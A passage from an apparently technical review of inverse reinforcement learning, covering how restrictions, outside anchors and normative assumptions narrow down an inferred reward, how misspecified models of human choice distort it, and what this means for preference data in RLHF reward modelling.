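For example, suppose 10 per cent of readers quit after episode 3 and 20 per cent after episode 4. The log odds of reading episode 4 are 2.2, and the value of having reached its end is 1.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, reading the episode is itself worth about 0.75. But if episode 3 ends on a cliffhanger, quitting there might be worth −1 rather than 0. Reading episode 4 would then be worth about −0.25, and people would read it only to find out what happened. Lee and colleagues used their estimates to compare pricing policies and recommended charging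 for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free.

### Restrictions on the reward

A restriction rules out some rewards altogether. The convention that Kang contrasts with the anchor action comes from adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017. Their method trains a classifier to tell the person's steps from those of a policy that is learning to imitate them. The classifier gives each step the score

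g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h a potential.

When training succeeds, this score equals the logarithm of the person's choice probability, so it adds no information beyond the person's behaviour. The method can separate the reward from the potential only because g depends only on the state. Kang shows that this restriction identifies the reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, training reaches its exact optimum, every action has a deterministic outcome, and the states are sufficiently connected.

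Two states are linked if the person can choose between them in a single step from some third state. The last condition requires that every state be reachable in one step from somewhere and that a chain of links connect any two states. If the learner added different potentials to two linked states, the scores of the actions leading to them would change by different amounts. A reward that ignores the action could not compensate for this, so any error in the potential must be the same in every state. The job that alternates between day and night shifts fails this condition because the worker can never choose between the two.

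The restriction can be very useful when it is true. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged ant that had learned to walk. After researchers disabled two of its legs, an imitation method whose reward had absorbed the old dynamics failed completely, but the ant learned to crawl with the reward from adversarial IRL.

In the building, the restriction is false, because leaving A directly and entering B have different rewards. If a learner imposes it anyway, a reward of 4.44 for being in B fits the behaviour perfectly, since 0.9 × 4.44 = 4. The learner would predict that 98 per cent of people would enter B even if the door to the exit were locked.

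More varied behaviour could expose this mistake. Suppose two doors lead from A to B. If the reward depends only on the state, the doors are equally good, and a Boltzmann-rational person uses each half the time. If people choose one door 80 per cent of the time, no reward of this form fits. Rawat and Rust point out that the restriction rarely holds in economics, where what people gain usually depends on what they do. Someone who knows the task may be able to say whether only the outcome matters, but the fact that the restriction makes the reward identifiable is no evidence that it holds.

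A learner can also restrict how the reward changes over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) allows a different reward at every step before a deadline. This creates more ambiguity, because the potential can also change at every step. The paper therefore looks for the reward with the fewest changes.

Suppose someone at A with two steps left moves to B 98.2 per cent of the time, while someone with the same reward but only one step left does so 0.7 per cent of the time. One explanation is that entering B is worth 9 at first and 0 later. Another is that leaving B is always worth 10, but the person with one step left has no time to collect it. The method selects the second explanation because it needs no change in the reward, and in this example that explanation is correct.

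The algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It finds the longest final period that a constant reward can explain, then does the same for the period before it, and so on. Shehab and colleagues prove that this gives the fewest possible changes and that the computing time grows only polynomially. But several rewards may tie, and the algorithm returns only one of them. Because it extends each period as far back as it can, it uses the earliest possible date for a change when the data allow several.

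Their other restriction is that the reward combines as few features as possible, but they don't specify the features in advance. Finding the smallest number is harder, so they use an approximation that a computer can solve efficiently.

Behaviour can refute a firm limit, such as "the person's preferences changed at most once", but not a preference for explanations with fewer changes, because a reward that changes at every step can explain any behaviour. Anyone who relies on such a limit should say why they believe it, for instance because the person changed jobs once during the study.

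### Anchors from outside the behaviour

A learner can study an unknown planner in a task where the reward is known, as in the example of paying Sam to solve puzzles, and apply what it learns to other tasks.

Once the woman has her gym membership, her choices show that exercising, including its discounted later benefits, is worth 1 less to her than going home. Suppose the learner knows that the later benefits are worth 30 to her, but not how much she discounts them. If she gives the next step a weight of 0.9, exercising itself must be worth −28, and if she gives it a weight of 0.5, exercising itself must be worth −16. A robot that discounts by 0.9 per step would recommend going home in the first case and the gym in the second.

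To find the weight, an experimenter could offer her a choice between money now and more money one step later. If she is indifferent between 10 now and 20 later, the weight is one half and the robot should recommend the gym. This assumes she values money in proportion to the amount and discounts exercise and money the same way. Her choices at the gym cannot test the second assumption, because a different weight for exercise would fit the same choices with a different reward.

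Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner without assuming a particular bias. Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite an anonymous draft of the work, describe two assumptions it relies on. The first is that the learner can study the planner in tasks with known rewards. The second is that the person is close to noisily rational, so a flexible model of the planner starts from noisy rationality and adapts to the person's systematic errors. Either assumption can distinguish a reward from its opposite, because a planner that always does the reverse of what someone wants is far from rational and would do badly in the tasks with known rewards.

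The results with simulated people were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the learned planner was only approximate, and the harm from its inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of the added flexibility.

When the reward is known, researchers can also infer what someone believes from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, the choice of where to serve then reveals how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning.

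Suppose the next point decides the game, β = 10, and a player serves wide 73 per cent of the time and down the middle otherwise. The log odds of serving wide are about 1, so the player believes that serving wide raises the chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. If match records show that it lowers the chance by 5 percentage points, that belief is false. A learner that did not know the reward could instead conclude that the player enjoys serving wide.

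Economists more often do the opposite. They assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which they call rational expectations, and then infer the reward. The learner cannot infer both beliefs and reward from the same choices without further assumptions. In tennis, the rules and the players' evident wish to win support fixing the reward, although the learner would still misinterpret a player who wanted to save energy for the next set.

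Another kind of outside information is how well people perform. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, learn from several people who each make mistakes. For each person k, someone must supply a limit εₖ on how far their return falls short of the best possible. A reward stays in the feasible set if

(best return under R) − (return of person k under R) ≤ εₖ for every k.

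Each extra demonstrator can therefore shrink the set but never enlarge it. To choose one reward from the set, the method uses a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators. It selects the reward under which the demonstrators beat the baseline by the largest average margin.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. Under the learned reward, they measured the gap between the highest possible return and the return of the truly optimal behaviour. The gap was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. For a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method fitted the combined behaviour of demonstrators who were all far from optimal. In a test with a language model, five demonstrators each knew one arithmetic tool. Their learned model scored the correct answer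 above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum entropy method.

The baseline rules out rewards under which the demonstrators and the baseline do equally well, but it does not remove shaping. Suppose everyone in the building goes through B, and the baseline picks either option at A with equal probability. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be at least 0 and add up to 1. The demonstrators' lead over the baseline is largest when the whole reward goes to entering B, because that step comes first and is not discounted. Like the rival reward, this one fails when the door is locked.

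The limits on people's mistakes also need outside support. In a process that never ends, a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies any set of limits. Unless the learner excludes such rewards, the data will never contradict the limits, however strict they are. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. A limit chosen this way depends on the developer's measure of performance, whereas a driving examiner, for example, could supply one from experience.

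### Normative assumptions

For Sam and his sweets, facts about other tasks may not be enough. Someone may have to say which parts of his behaviour express what he wants and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions of this kind would let a learner infer the rest from data. They suggest starting with what people already agree is irrational.

Armstrong has also proposed treating regret as a sign of a mistake. In Sam's case, the rule could be that if he eats a sweet and later regrets it, the reward for abstaining must be higher than the reward for eating. This rules out the explanations that he wants the sweet and that he has no preference. The remaining explanations are that he is weak-willed or that he always acts against his own wants. These involve very different planners, but a robot should keep the sweets off his desk in either case, so it can decide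 what to do without identifying the planner.

Sam's behaviour cannot show that the rule is false. He might express regret only because his colleagues expect it, or feel it only because he has forgotten how much he enjoyed the sweet. But if he regrets eating sweets on some days and regrets refusing them on others, the rule implies that each option is better than the other. The learner must then drop the rule or accept that Sam's reward changes from day to day.

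Other normative assumptions look more neutral than they are. Economists have long used revealed preference, which treats what people choose as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an acceptable approximation in many cases, but note that failing to reach an achievable goal does not mean that someone wanted to fail. A learner could instead assume that people make the best use of limited time and brainpower, perhaps in the environments where humans evolved. That would explain many biases, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumption is extremely difficult to apply and treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution selected for.

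Someone has to choose among these assumptions, and reasonable people disagree. One example is the Allais paradox. Offered a certain £1 million or a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. If u is the value of a sum of money and nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies that

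0.11 u(£1 million) > 0.10 u(£5 million),

and the second implies the reverse.

This pattern could be a mistake, or it could show that people value certainty for its own sake. A robot managing someone's savings would pay for certainty only in the second case. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a 1974 study of this paradox by Slovic and Tversky for their earlier point that people disagree about what is rational and can change their minds.

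They conclude that the extra information in any account of a person's wants and mistakes reflects the culture and personality of whoever wrote it, and how the issue was presented to them. Letting Sam decide for himself only partly avoids this. He probably has the best claim to say what counts as a mistake in his own life, but people miss some of their own biases. Someone also still has to decide when to ask him, how to phrase the question and whether he can change his answer later.

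### Adding assumptions until one reward remains

Many methods add assumptions until only one reward is left. This gives a definite answer but doesn't show which parts of it came from the data. Manski instead reports the full range of possibilities, starting with the weakest assumptions and showing how the range narrows as the assumptions get stronger. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that fewer people will believe, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

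We can apply this to the earlier question of how much better it is to go through B than to leave directly once the door to T is locked, again assuming β = 1. The first four rows below add one assumption at a time. In the last two, the learner instead completes the third row with an exact anchor.

| Assumptions | Advantage of going through B |
|---|---|
| No limit on rewards | Anything |
| Every step is worth between 0 and 10 | −5 to 13 |
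| Also, the dead end is worth 0 | −5 to 4 |
| Also, leaving from B is worth at least 8 | −5 to −3.2 |
| Third row, with leaving from B worth exactly 10 | −5 |
| Third row, with leaving from B worth exactly 0 | 4 |

The assumption in the fourth row is enough to make the decision, since leaving directly is better throughout the range. Given the third row, the learner needs to know only that leaving from B is worth more than 4.44. A courier who won't reveal the exact fee might still confirm that it is above 5. The decision doesn't need an exact anchor, and a wrong one, like that in the last row, would reverse the advice. Some predictions, such as the effect of the bonus for leaving directly, need no anchor.

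The table also shows which assumption people should examine. In the third row, the decision still depends on the reward for leaving from B, so the next query should be about that reward. This dependence is harder to see when a method fixes every anchor at the start and reports one number.

Manski's approach has drawbacks too. The ranges can be too wide to guide a decision, and a robot still needs a rule for acting under uncertainty, such as minimising its worst-case loss. Someone also has to decide which assumptions to include in the table and in what order. Leaving out an assumption that many people find plausible can make the results look more certain than they are.

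When the assumptions are normative, the rows may imply opposite actions. The robot should put the sweets out if Sam's actions show what he wants, but keep them away if his regret does. Averaging the two would hide the disagreement. The robot could instead show Sam both rows and ask which he wants it to follow, or look for an option acceptable under both, such as keeping the sweets in a cupboard down the corridor.

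## What happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong?

Showing Sam both rules and asking him to choose helps only if the robot interprets his answer correctly. The same applies to every method for choosing questions, because each one scores a question by what the answers would mean under an assumed behavioural model. If the model is wrong, the question with the highest score can lead the learner to a false conclusion.

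The single-step question that separates the true reward from its rival can mislead a learner that assumes the wrong model of the person. Suppose the learner assumes that people compare steps by their rewards, with β = 1. It then predicts that someone with the true reward will pick the step to B over the direct exit 0.7 per cent of the time, and that someone with the rival will pick it 98.2 per cent of the time. But if people judge how good a decision each step is, like the courier who thinks ahead to the fee, someone with the true reward also picks the step to B 98.2 per cent of the time, because leaving directly is 4 worse than going to B under that reward. This matches the learner's prediction for the rival, so repeating the question makes the learner more certain of the wrong reward.

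### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare fragments of behaviour in this way. They score a fragment by how far its actions fall short of the best ones:

shortfall = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)].

V* is the best return available from a state, and Q* is the value of an action. The person prefers fragment 1 to fragment 2 with probability

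1 / (1 + exp(shortfall₁ − shortfall₂)).

Knox and colleagues use "regret" to mean the shortfall in the behaviour a person watches, not the loss from a robot acting on the wrong reward.

In one example, Knox and colleagues compare a car that is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet with a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Adding up the rewards so far favours the first car, but they suspect that most people would prefer the second.

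They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, covering all pairs of fragments, determine a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. If people add up rewards instead, they show that this can fail in three situations:

- **The answers contain no noise.** They then reveal only an order, which may not settle choices between gambles.
- **Routes from the same state can have different lengths.** Knox and colleagues compare fragments of equal length, so adding the same number to every step changes no answer. But it can change whether a longer route is worthwhile.
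- **Each fragment is a single step.** The answers then contain no information about the discount.

Skalse and colleagues avoid these problems in their more favourable result for summed rewards by assuming noisy answers, a known discount and comparisons with an empty fragment.

The guarantee for shortfalls covers only the environment in which people make the comparisons. The shortfalls in the building show why.

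| Step | True reward | Rival reward | Shortfall under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B to T | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A to T | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Shaping shifts V* and Q* by the same amount, so it never changes the shortfall between them. When people judge the decisions in each fragment, the learner can therefore learn from their comparisons which way to go in the open building, but it can't learn what to do once the door is locked from any comparison of fragments recorded while the building was open.

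Knox and colleagues also collected people's preferences in a deterministic grid world. The shortfall model predicted these preferences better than summed rewards did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that matched people's preferences better. This evidence covers only one kind of task. The model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they know little about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or questionnaire design can influence which they judge. The instructions should specify which to judge, because a poor decision can have an excellent outcome, as when someone buys a winning lottery ticket.

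If each action has only one possible outcome, the two models agree about complete routes that start in the same place. A designer who doesn't know how people judge fragments can therefore safely ask about such routes, but the answers won't determine the reward's shaping.

### When is an error harmless?

Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the behavioural model a learner can tolerate. They first published such conditions in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the one the person follows, each of which turns a reward into a policy. If the true reward is R, the learner sees g(R) and looks for a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The analyst decides when two rewards count as equivalent, for example when they have the same optimal policies. The assumed model f is then robust to g if

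1. f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the learner's answer is good enough;
2. f can produce every policy that g can, so the learner never sees behaviour it considers impossible;
3. f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were right; and
4. f and g are different.

This definition implies that we can find every error f tolerates by applying f after each transformation that maps every reward to an equivalent one. Suppose f is robust to g. By condition 2, every reward R has some counterpart t(R) for which f(t(R)) = g(R), and by condition 1, t(R) is equivalent to R. The person therefore behaves exactly as f predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. Conversely, condition 3 ensures that f is robust to any g constructed this way.

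For example, suppose the learner assumes Boltzmann choices and needs the correct ranking of all policies. Only shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling preserve that ranking. Shaping and S′-redistribution leave Boltzmann behaviour unchanged, so they produce no new behavioural model g. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A wrong β is therefore the only error that still lets the learner get the correct ranking.

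| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any noise that makes the best actions the most likely and never rules an action out | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on varied choices |

Confusing the maximum causal entropy model with the Boltzmann model can lead a learner to rank options wrongly. Suppose that β = 1 and that a person can either leave directly for a return of 5 or enter a room with ten identical doors, any of which gives a total return of 4. A maximum causal entropy person also values having many choices, which adds 0.9 × log 10, or about 2.1, to the value of entering the room, so they enter it about three times in four. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choices wrongly concludes that the room offers the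 higher return.

### Small errors in the discount and the dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is robust to any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, unless the person's actions have no effect on which state they reach next.

Suppose people discount by 0.9, but the learner and the robot both use 0.91. One person has the true reward, and another gets 900 for entering B, −990 for leaving B and 5 for the direct exit. The second reward is the first shaped with a potential of 1,000 at B, so the two people behave identically and the learner must give the same answer for both. With a discount of 0.91, however, the route through B is worth 9.1 under the first reward and −0.9 under the second. The robot should go through B for the first person and leave directly for the second, but it will act the same way for both, so it will be wrong for one of them.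 A smaller error in the discount has the same effect if the potential is large enough.

If the person's discount is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.91, having the robot plan with 0.9 does not help. The learner can't tell apart rewards that differ by shaping with a discount of 0.91, and these rewards can have different optimal policies when the robot plans with 0.9.

A similar proof covers the dynamics, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between rewards, from 0 when they rank all policies the same way to 1 when they are opposites. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour under the person's real discount or dynamics can be a distance of 1 apart. The learner gives the same answer for both, so that answer must be at least 0.5 from one of them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes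 that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

These are worst cases, and the example depends on rewards close to 1,000 cancelling almost exactly. If the reward for every step in the building lies between −10 and 10, changing the discount by 0.01 changes the value of a route by at most 0.1. The same error in the discount can matter more in longer tasks. Suppose someone is indifferent between 10 now and a prize 100 steps away. If their discount is 0.99, the prize is worth about 27 when it arrives. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.98 will infer that it is worth about 75.

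Skalse and Abate also show that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. Their proof uses people who are almost indifferent between their options. With β = 1, someone whose options differ in reward by 0.001 picks the better one 50.025 per cent of the time, so a tiny error makes the other option look better. The distance measure ignores scale, so it counts this reversal as a complete failure, although a robot that chooses the wrong option loses only 0.001 in reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards with such small differences may be unlikely and suggest excluding them.

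### When better models give better rewards

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It measures the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, the average log ratio between the probabilities of the person's actions under the real behaviour and under the model.

The first theorem is still discouraging. When actions can vary continuously, any dataset could come from a person who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model and for whom every observed action is the most likely one. Even then, the squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half the largest possible.

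The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In one example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and people with a particular kind of reward choose numbers in a tiny interval a billion times more often than the model predicts. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still do so only about once in a thousand choices. Seeing such a choice should reveal their reward, but the learner treats it as ordinary. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because people's biases would not normally line up with the actions a researcher happened to record.

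They then prove a positive result. If θ is the true set of reward parameters and θ̂ is the learner's estimate,

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence in the states the person visits).

The number c measures how sharply the log probability of each action curves as the reward parameters change. It must be positive for every action and in every direction, a condition called strong log-concavity. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, so the bound on the error falls by about 29 per cent.

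This condition excludes the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's negative results. If all three rewards in the building are unknown, shaping can change them without changing behaviour, so there is no curvature in that direction and no guarantee. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a unique reward. Even if the only unknown is the difference in value between the two routes, the curvature at a difference of 4 is 0.018, which makes 2/c at least 113, so the guarantee is weak for people who rarely make mistakes.

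Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount can cause. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, their bound is about 7.3. A model that assigns equal probability to all four actions has a divergence of at most log 4, or about 1.4. The bound shows that the divergence shrinks as the discounts get closer, but not that a discount error of 0.01 is small enough.

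Their experiments are more reassuring. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or cross a grid with lava to reach a goal. The learner had to infer the goal's reward. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The researchers gradually made the person more overconfident about controlling their moves, or more short-sighted. Small departures from the assumed behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad.

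The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Mixing more of the imitation policy into the assumed model improved the estimate of the landing pad's position.

This supports work on better models, but each experiment had only one unknown number. Mixing in the human policy also moves the model straight towards the right answer, whereas a real improvement might correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out. Skalse and Abate also object that the distance between reward parameters can be misleading, since doubling every reward may change the parameters a lot without changing which policy is best. They add that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

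### Options the person never considered

A model can correctly describe how people choose and still be wrong about which options they were choosing from. Suppose a visitor has never noticed the door to B and leaves directly every day. A learner that assumes the visitor knew about both routes will infer that the direct exit is better, and will become more confident in this mistake with each visit.

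In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this problem in four simulated grids with lava and a goal. They gave the person and the robot different lists of possible routes. The person chose the best route on their own list, and the robot interpreted that choice using its list. They tested six pairs of lists in each grid, for a total of 24 cases per kind of error. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real list, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

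| Was the best route on the person's list? | Robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some routes missing, others added | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.228 |
| No | Some routes missing, others added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These can happen when the person picks the better of two bad routes, and every other route on the robot's list is better than the one they picked. To the robot, the person appears to have chosen the longest route with the most lava, so it concludes that they prefer long routes and lava.

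The first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the lists reverses the sign of the regret if the person would choose the same route from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is therefore zero if each pair of lists is as likely as the swapped pair.

They suggest that robots should err on the side of a long list, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. But a long list can also lead the robot to a wrong conclusion. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so missed a route that avoided the lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected this route, and its regret was 0.666. Asking people which options they considered would address the cause more directly than using a long list.

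### More information, less room for error

Skalse and Abate prove that a model satisfying condition 3 tolerates some error if and only if its data distinguish between some rewards that are equivalent for the intended use. If equivalent rewards always produce the same behaviour, replacing a reward with an equivalent one leaves f unchanged, so there is no different g to tolerate. A model therefore tolerates no error when the intended use requires every distinction the model can make.

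They take this to suggest that less ambiguous models are also less robust. For a fixed use, however, the theorem implies the opposite. Boltzmann behaviour is less ambiguous than optimal behaviour, yet when the learner needs only an optimal policy, the Boltzmann model tolerates many errors and the optimality model tolerates none. The fragility comes from relying on the extra detail that a less ambiguous model provides about the reward.

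Suppose someone in the building takes the worse route on one walk in ten, no matter how much worse it is. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choices with β = 1 infers that the route through B is worth 2.2 more than the direct exit, although the real difference is 4. The learner ranks the two routes correctly despite its wrong noise model, but it underestimates the difference between them. If someone then adds a bonus of 3 for leaving directly, the learner infers that the direct exit is now 0.8 better, when the route through B is still 1 better.

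The same trade-off affects the choice between kinds of data. Noisy comparisons of fragments leave less of the reward undetermined than any other source in the catalogue, but only if people add up rewards. Comparisons of complete routes leave more undetermined, but can be interpreted the same way whether people judge rewards or decisions. They are the safer choice if the designer's decision depends only on what complete routes reveal. If it depends on shaping, the designer has to either accept a question whose answer relies more heavily on the assumed model of the person or change the environment, and should test that model before relying on the answer.

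### Checking the model

A good fit to the data is weak evidence for a model of the person. Any policy that gives every action nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward, so choices in one environment cannot refute the Boltzmann model if the reward can take any form. Testing the model requires data that it could fail to predict.

Repeating questions can test the form of the noise. Under the Boltzmann model, the log odds of a correct answer to "best or middle?" and "middle or worst?" must add up to the log odds of a correct answer to "best or worst?". If people are right 90 per cent of the time on each of the first two questions, they should make about 1 mistake in 100 on the third. Someone whose error rate does not depend on the stakes would make about 10 in 100. This argument is purely arithmetic, and in practice people may remember their earlier answers. The test also misses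 systematic errors. For example, people who judge decisions would pass it, because differences in shortfall add up in the same way.

Another check is to fit the model to one type of question and predict the answers to another type, on which rival models disagree. Suppose people judge decisions, but the learner assumes they add up rewards. From comparisons of single steps with one another and with nothing, it infers rewards of 0 for A to B, 0 for B to T and −4 for the direct exit. These differ from the true rewards only by shaping, so they correctly predict every comparison of complete routes in the open building. But if the door is locked and the dead end is worth 0, the learner expects almost everyone to enter B, when almost everyone leaves directly. Knox and colleagues' study supports comparing models by their predictions, since its data from real people favoured one model over the other.

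A designer can also infer the reward under several plausible models and check whether the recommended action changes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann choices. Assuming the wrong model worsened the learner's results far more than a change of bias did when the learner knew the bias. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away, and the Boltzmann learner concludes that the larger one is not worth much more. Such errors are a reason to compare several models, but agreement between them is reassuring only if one of them is roughly right.

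Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default policy as soon as a person picks an option that was not on its list. They also propose that the robot look for choices that seem unrealistic given its list and check the list with the person, but they leave testing this procedure to future work.

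## Do these results help design preference data for language models?

The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude have all used human feedback to train their models. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to many such choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

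Most reward models are trained on the assumption that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model (1952), which is the Boltzmann model of comparisons from earlier sections with β = 1. The prompt x corresponds to the starting state, each answer y to a complete route, and the score r(x, y) to the route's return.

### A free constant for every prompt

People's choices depend only on the difference between two scores. Suppose we add a number b(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x:

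r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x).

Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how those answers compare, so no amount of data comparing them can determine the constant. Comparing answers to different prompts would at least determine how the prompts' constants differ. The usual procedure only compares answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's constant remains undetermined.

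The constant also cancels when the developer trains the language model. Training usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, λ times the KL divergence between the new model π and the original model π₀. The best policy is then

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding b(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/λ), which leaves the policy unchanged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, depends on this cancellation. It writes each score as λ log(π/π₀) + λ log Z(x), and never has to calculate Z(x) because that term is the same for both answers.

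Suppose a second reward differs from the first only in its constants, adding 5 to the answers about a drug dose and subtracting 5 from the poems.

| Prompt | Answer | True score | Rival score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | Correct | 1 | 6 |
| Drug dose | Wrong | −2 | 3 |
| Poem | Good | 4 | −1 |
| Poem | Flat | 2 | −3 |

Under both rewards, people choose the correct dose over the wrong one 95.3 per cent of the time and the good poem over the flat one 88.1 per cent of the time. If the original model writes each answer half the time and λ = 1, the trained model gives the better answers with these same probabilities, whichever reward the developer uses.

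Suppose the developer filters out every answer that doesn't score above 0. With the true reward, the filter removes the wrong dose, but with the rival it keeps the wrong dose and removes both poems. The comparisons are sufficient, by the earlier test, for training the model, but not for setting one threshold across prompts.

Combining reward models can cause the same problem within a single prompt. Suppose a second reward model scores politeness, giving the correct dose 2 and the wrong dose 3. A cautious developer might rate each answer by the lower of its two scores. Under the true reward, the correct dose then gets 1 and the wrong dose gets −2. Under the rival reward, they get 2 and 3, so the wrong dose ranks higher. If the developer adds the two scores instead, the constant cancels and the correct dose ranks higher under both rewards.

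### Comparing answers to different prompts

We can tell the two rewards apart by asking whether the correct dose is a better answer than the flat poem. People choose the dose 27 per cent of the time under the true reward and almost always under the rival.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) studied questions of this kind in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, but with a different aim. They point out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both answers to have the same prompt, and they prove that mixing prompts should produce fewer wrong labels. The proof assumes that the scores of answers to any one prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and that this distribution has the same shape for every prompt but may differ in centre and width. It also assumes that people are more accurate when the gap between two answers' scores is larger, with diminishing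 returns. Mixing prompts helps because prompts differ in their average scores, so answers to different prompts tend to be further apart in score than answers to the same prompt.

For example, suppose β = 1 and the scores of answers to each prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. People then label 67.5 per cent of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompts' average scores also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, people label 77.8 per cent of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

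More correct labels do not necessarily make the data more useful. A cross-prompt label may mostly show that poems score higher than medical answers, which doesn't help anyone choose between two poems. As we saw earlier, when the gap between two scores is large, the label also reveals little about its size. In their analysis of how well a neural network can estimate rewards, Sun and colleagues note that comparisons should involve answers with fairly similar scores.

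In their experiments, however, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better answers than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The researchers used six language models, two public datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 40,000 comparisons in the main setting. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 500 answers to each prompt. The advantage of cross-prompt comparisons was largest when the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs resembled the pairs of similar quality.

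This test cannot show whether fixing the constant is useful, because picking the best answer to a single prompt never depends on the constant. The gain came from wider gaps between the answers. A developer who wants a filter with a single threshold has good theoretical reasons to ask cross-prompt questions, but this experiment provides no evidence that they help.

The labels also came from existing reward models, which score every answer on a single scale that people may not have. Someone comparing a dose with a poem might judge which answer is more useful, or which comes closer to the best possible answer to its own prompt. The second standard would give every perfect answer the same score, however trivial the prompt. For a filter, asking people directly whether an answer is good enough to keep may be clearer.

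### People who want different things

Reward models usually pool the choices of many people as though one person had made them all. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ask in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* whether such data can reveal how preferences vary. In their model, a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as relevance and style. The weights w differ between people and follow an unknown distribution f. Each person makes only one choice, but the number of people is unlimited.

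They prove that choices between two answers do not identify f. Suppose half the population has weights w and the other half has −w. If d is the difference between the answers' features, the share of people who choose the first answer is

½ σ(w · d) + ½ σ(−w · d) = ½, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Every comparison splits evenly whatever w is, so a population strongly divided over style looks the same as one divided over relevance or one that cares about neither.

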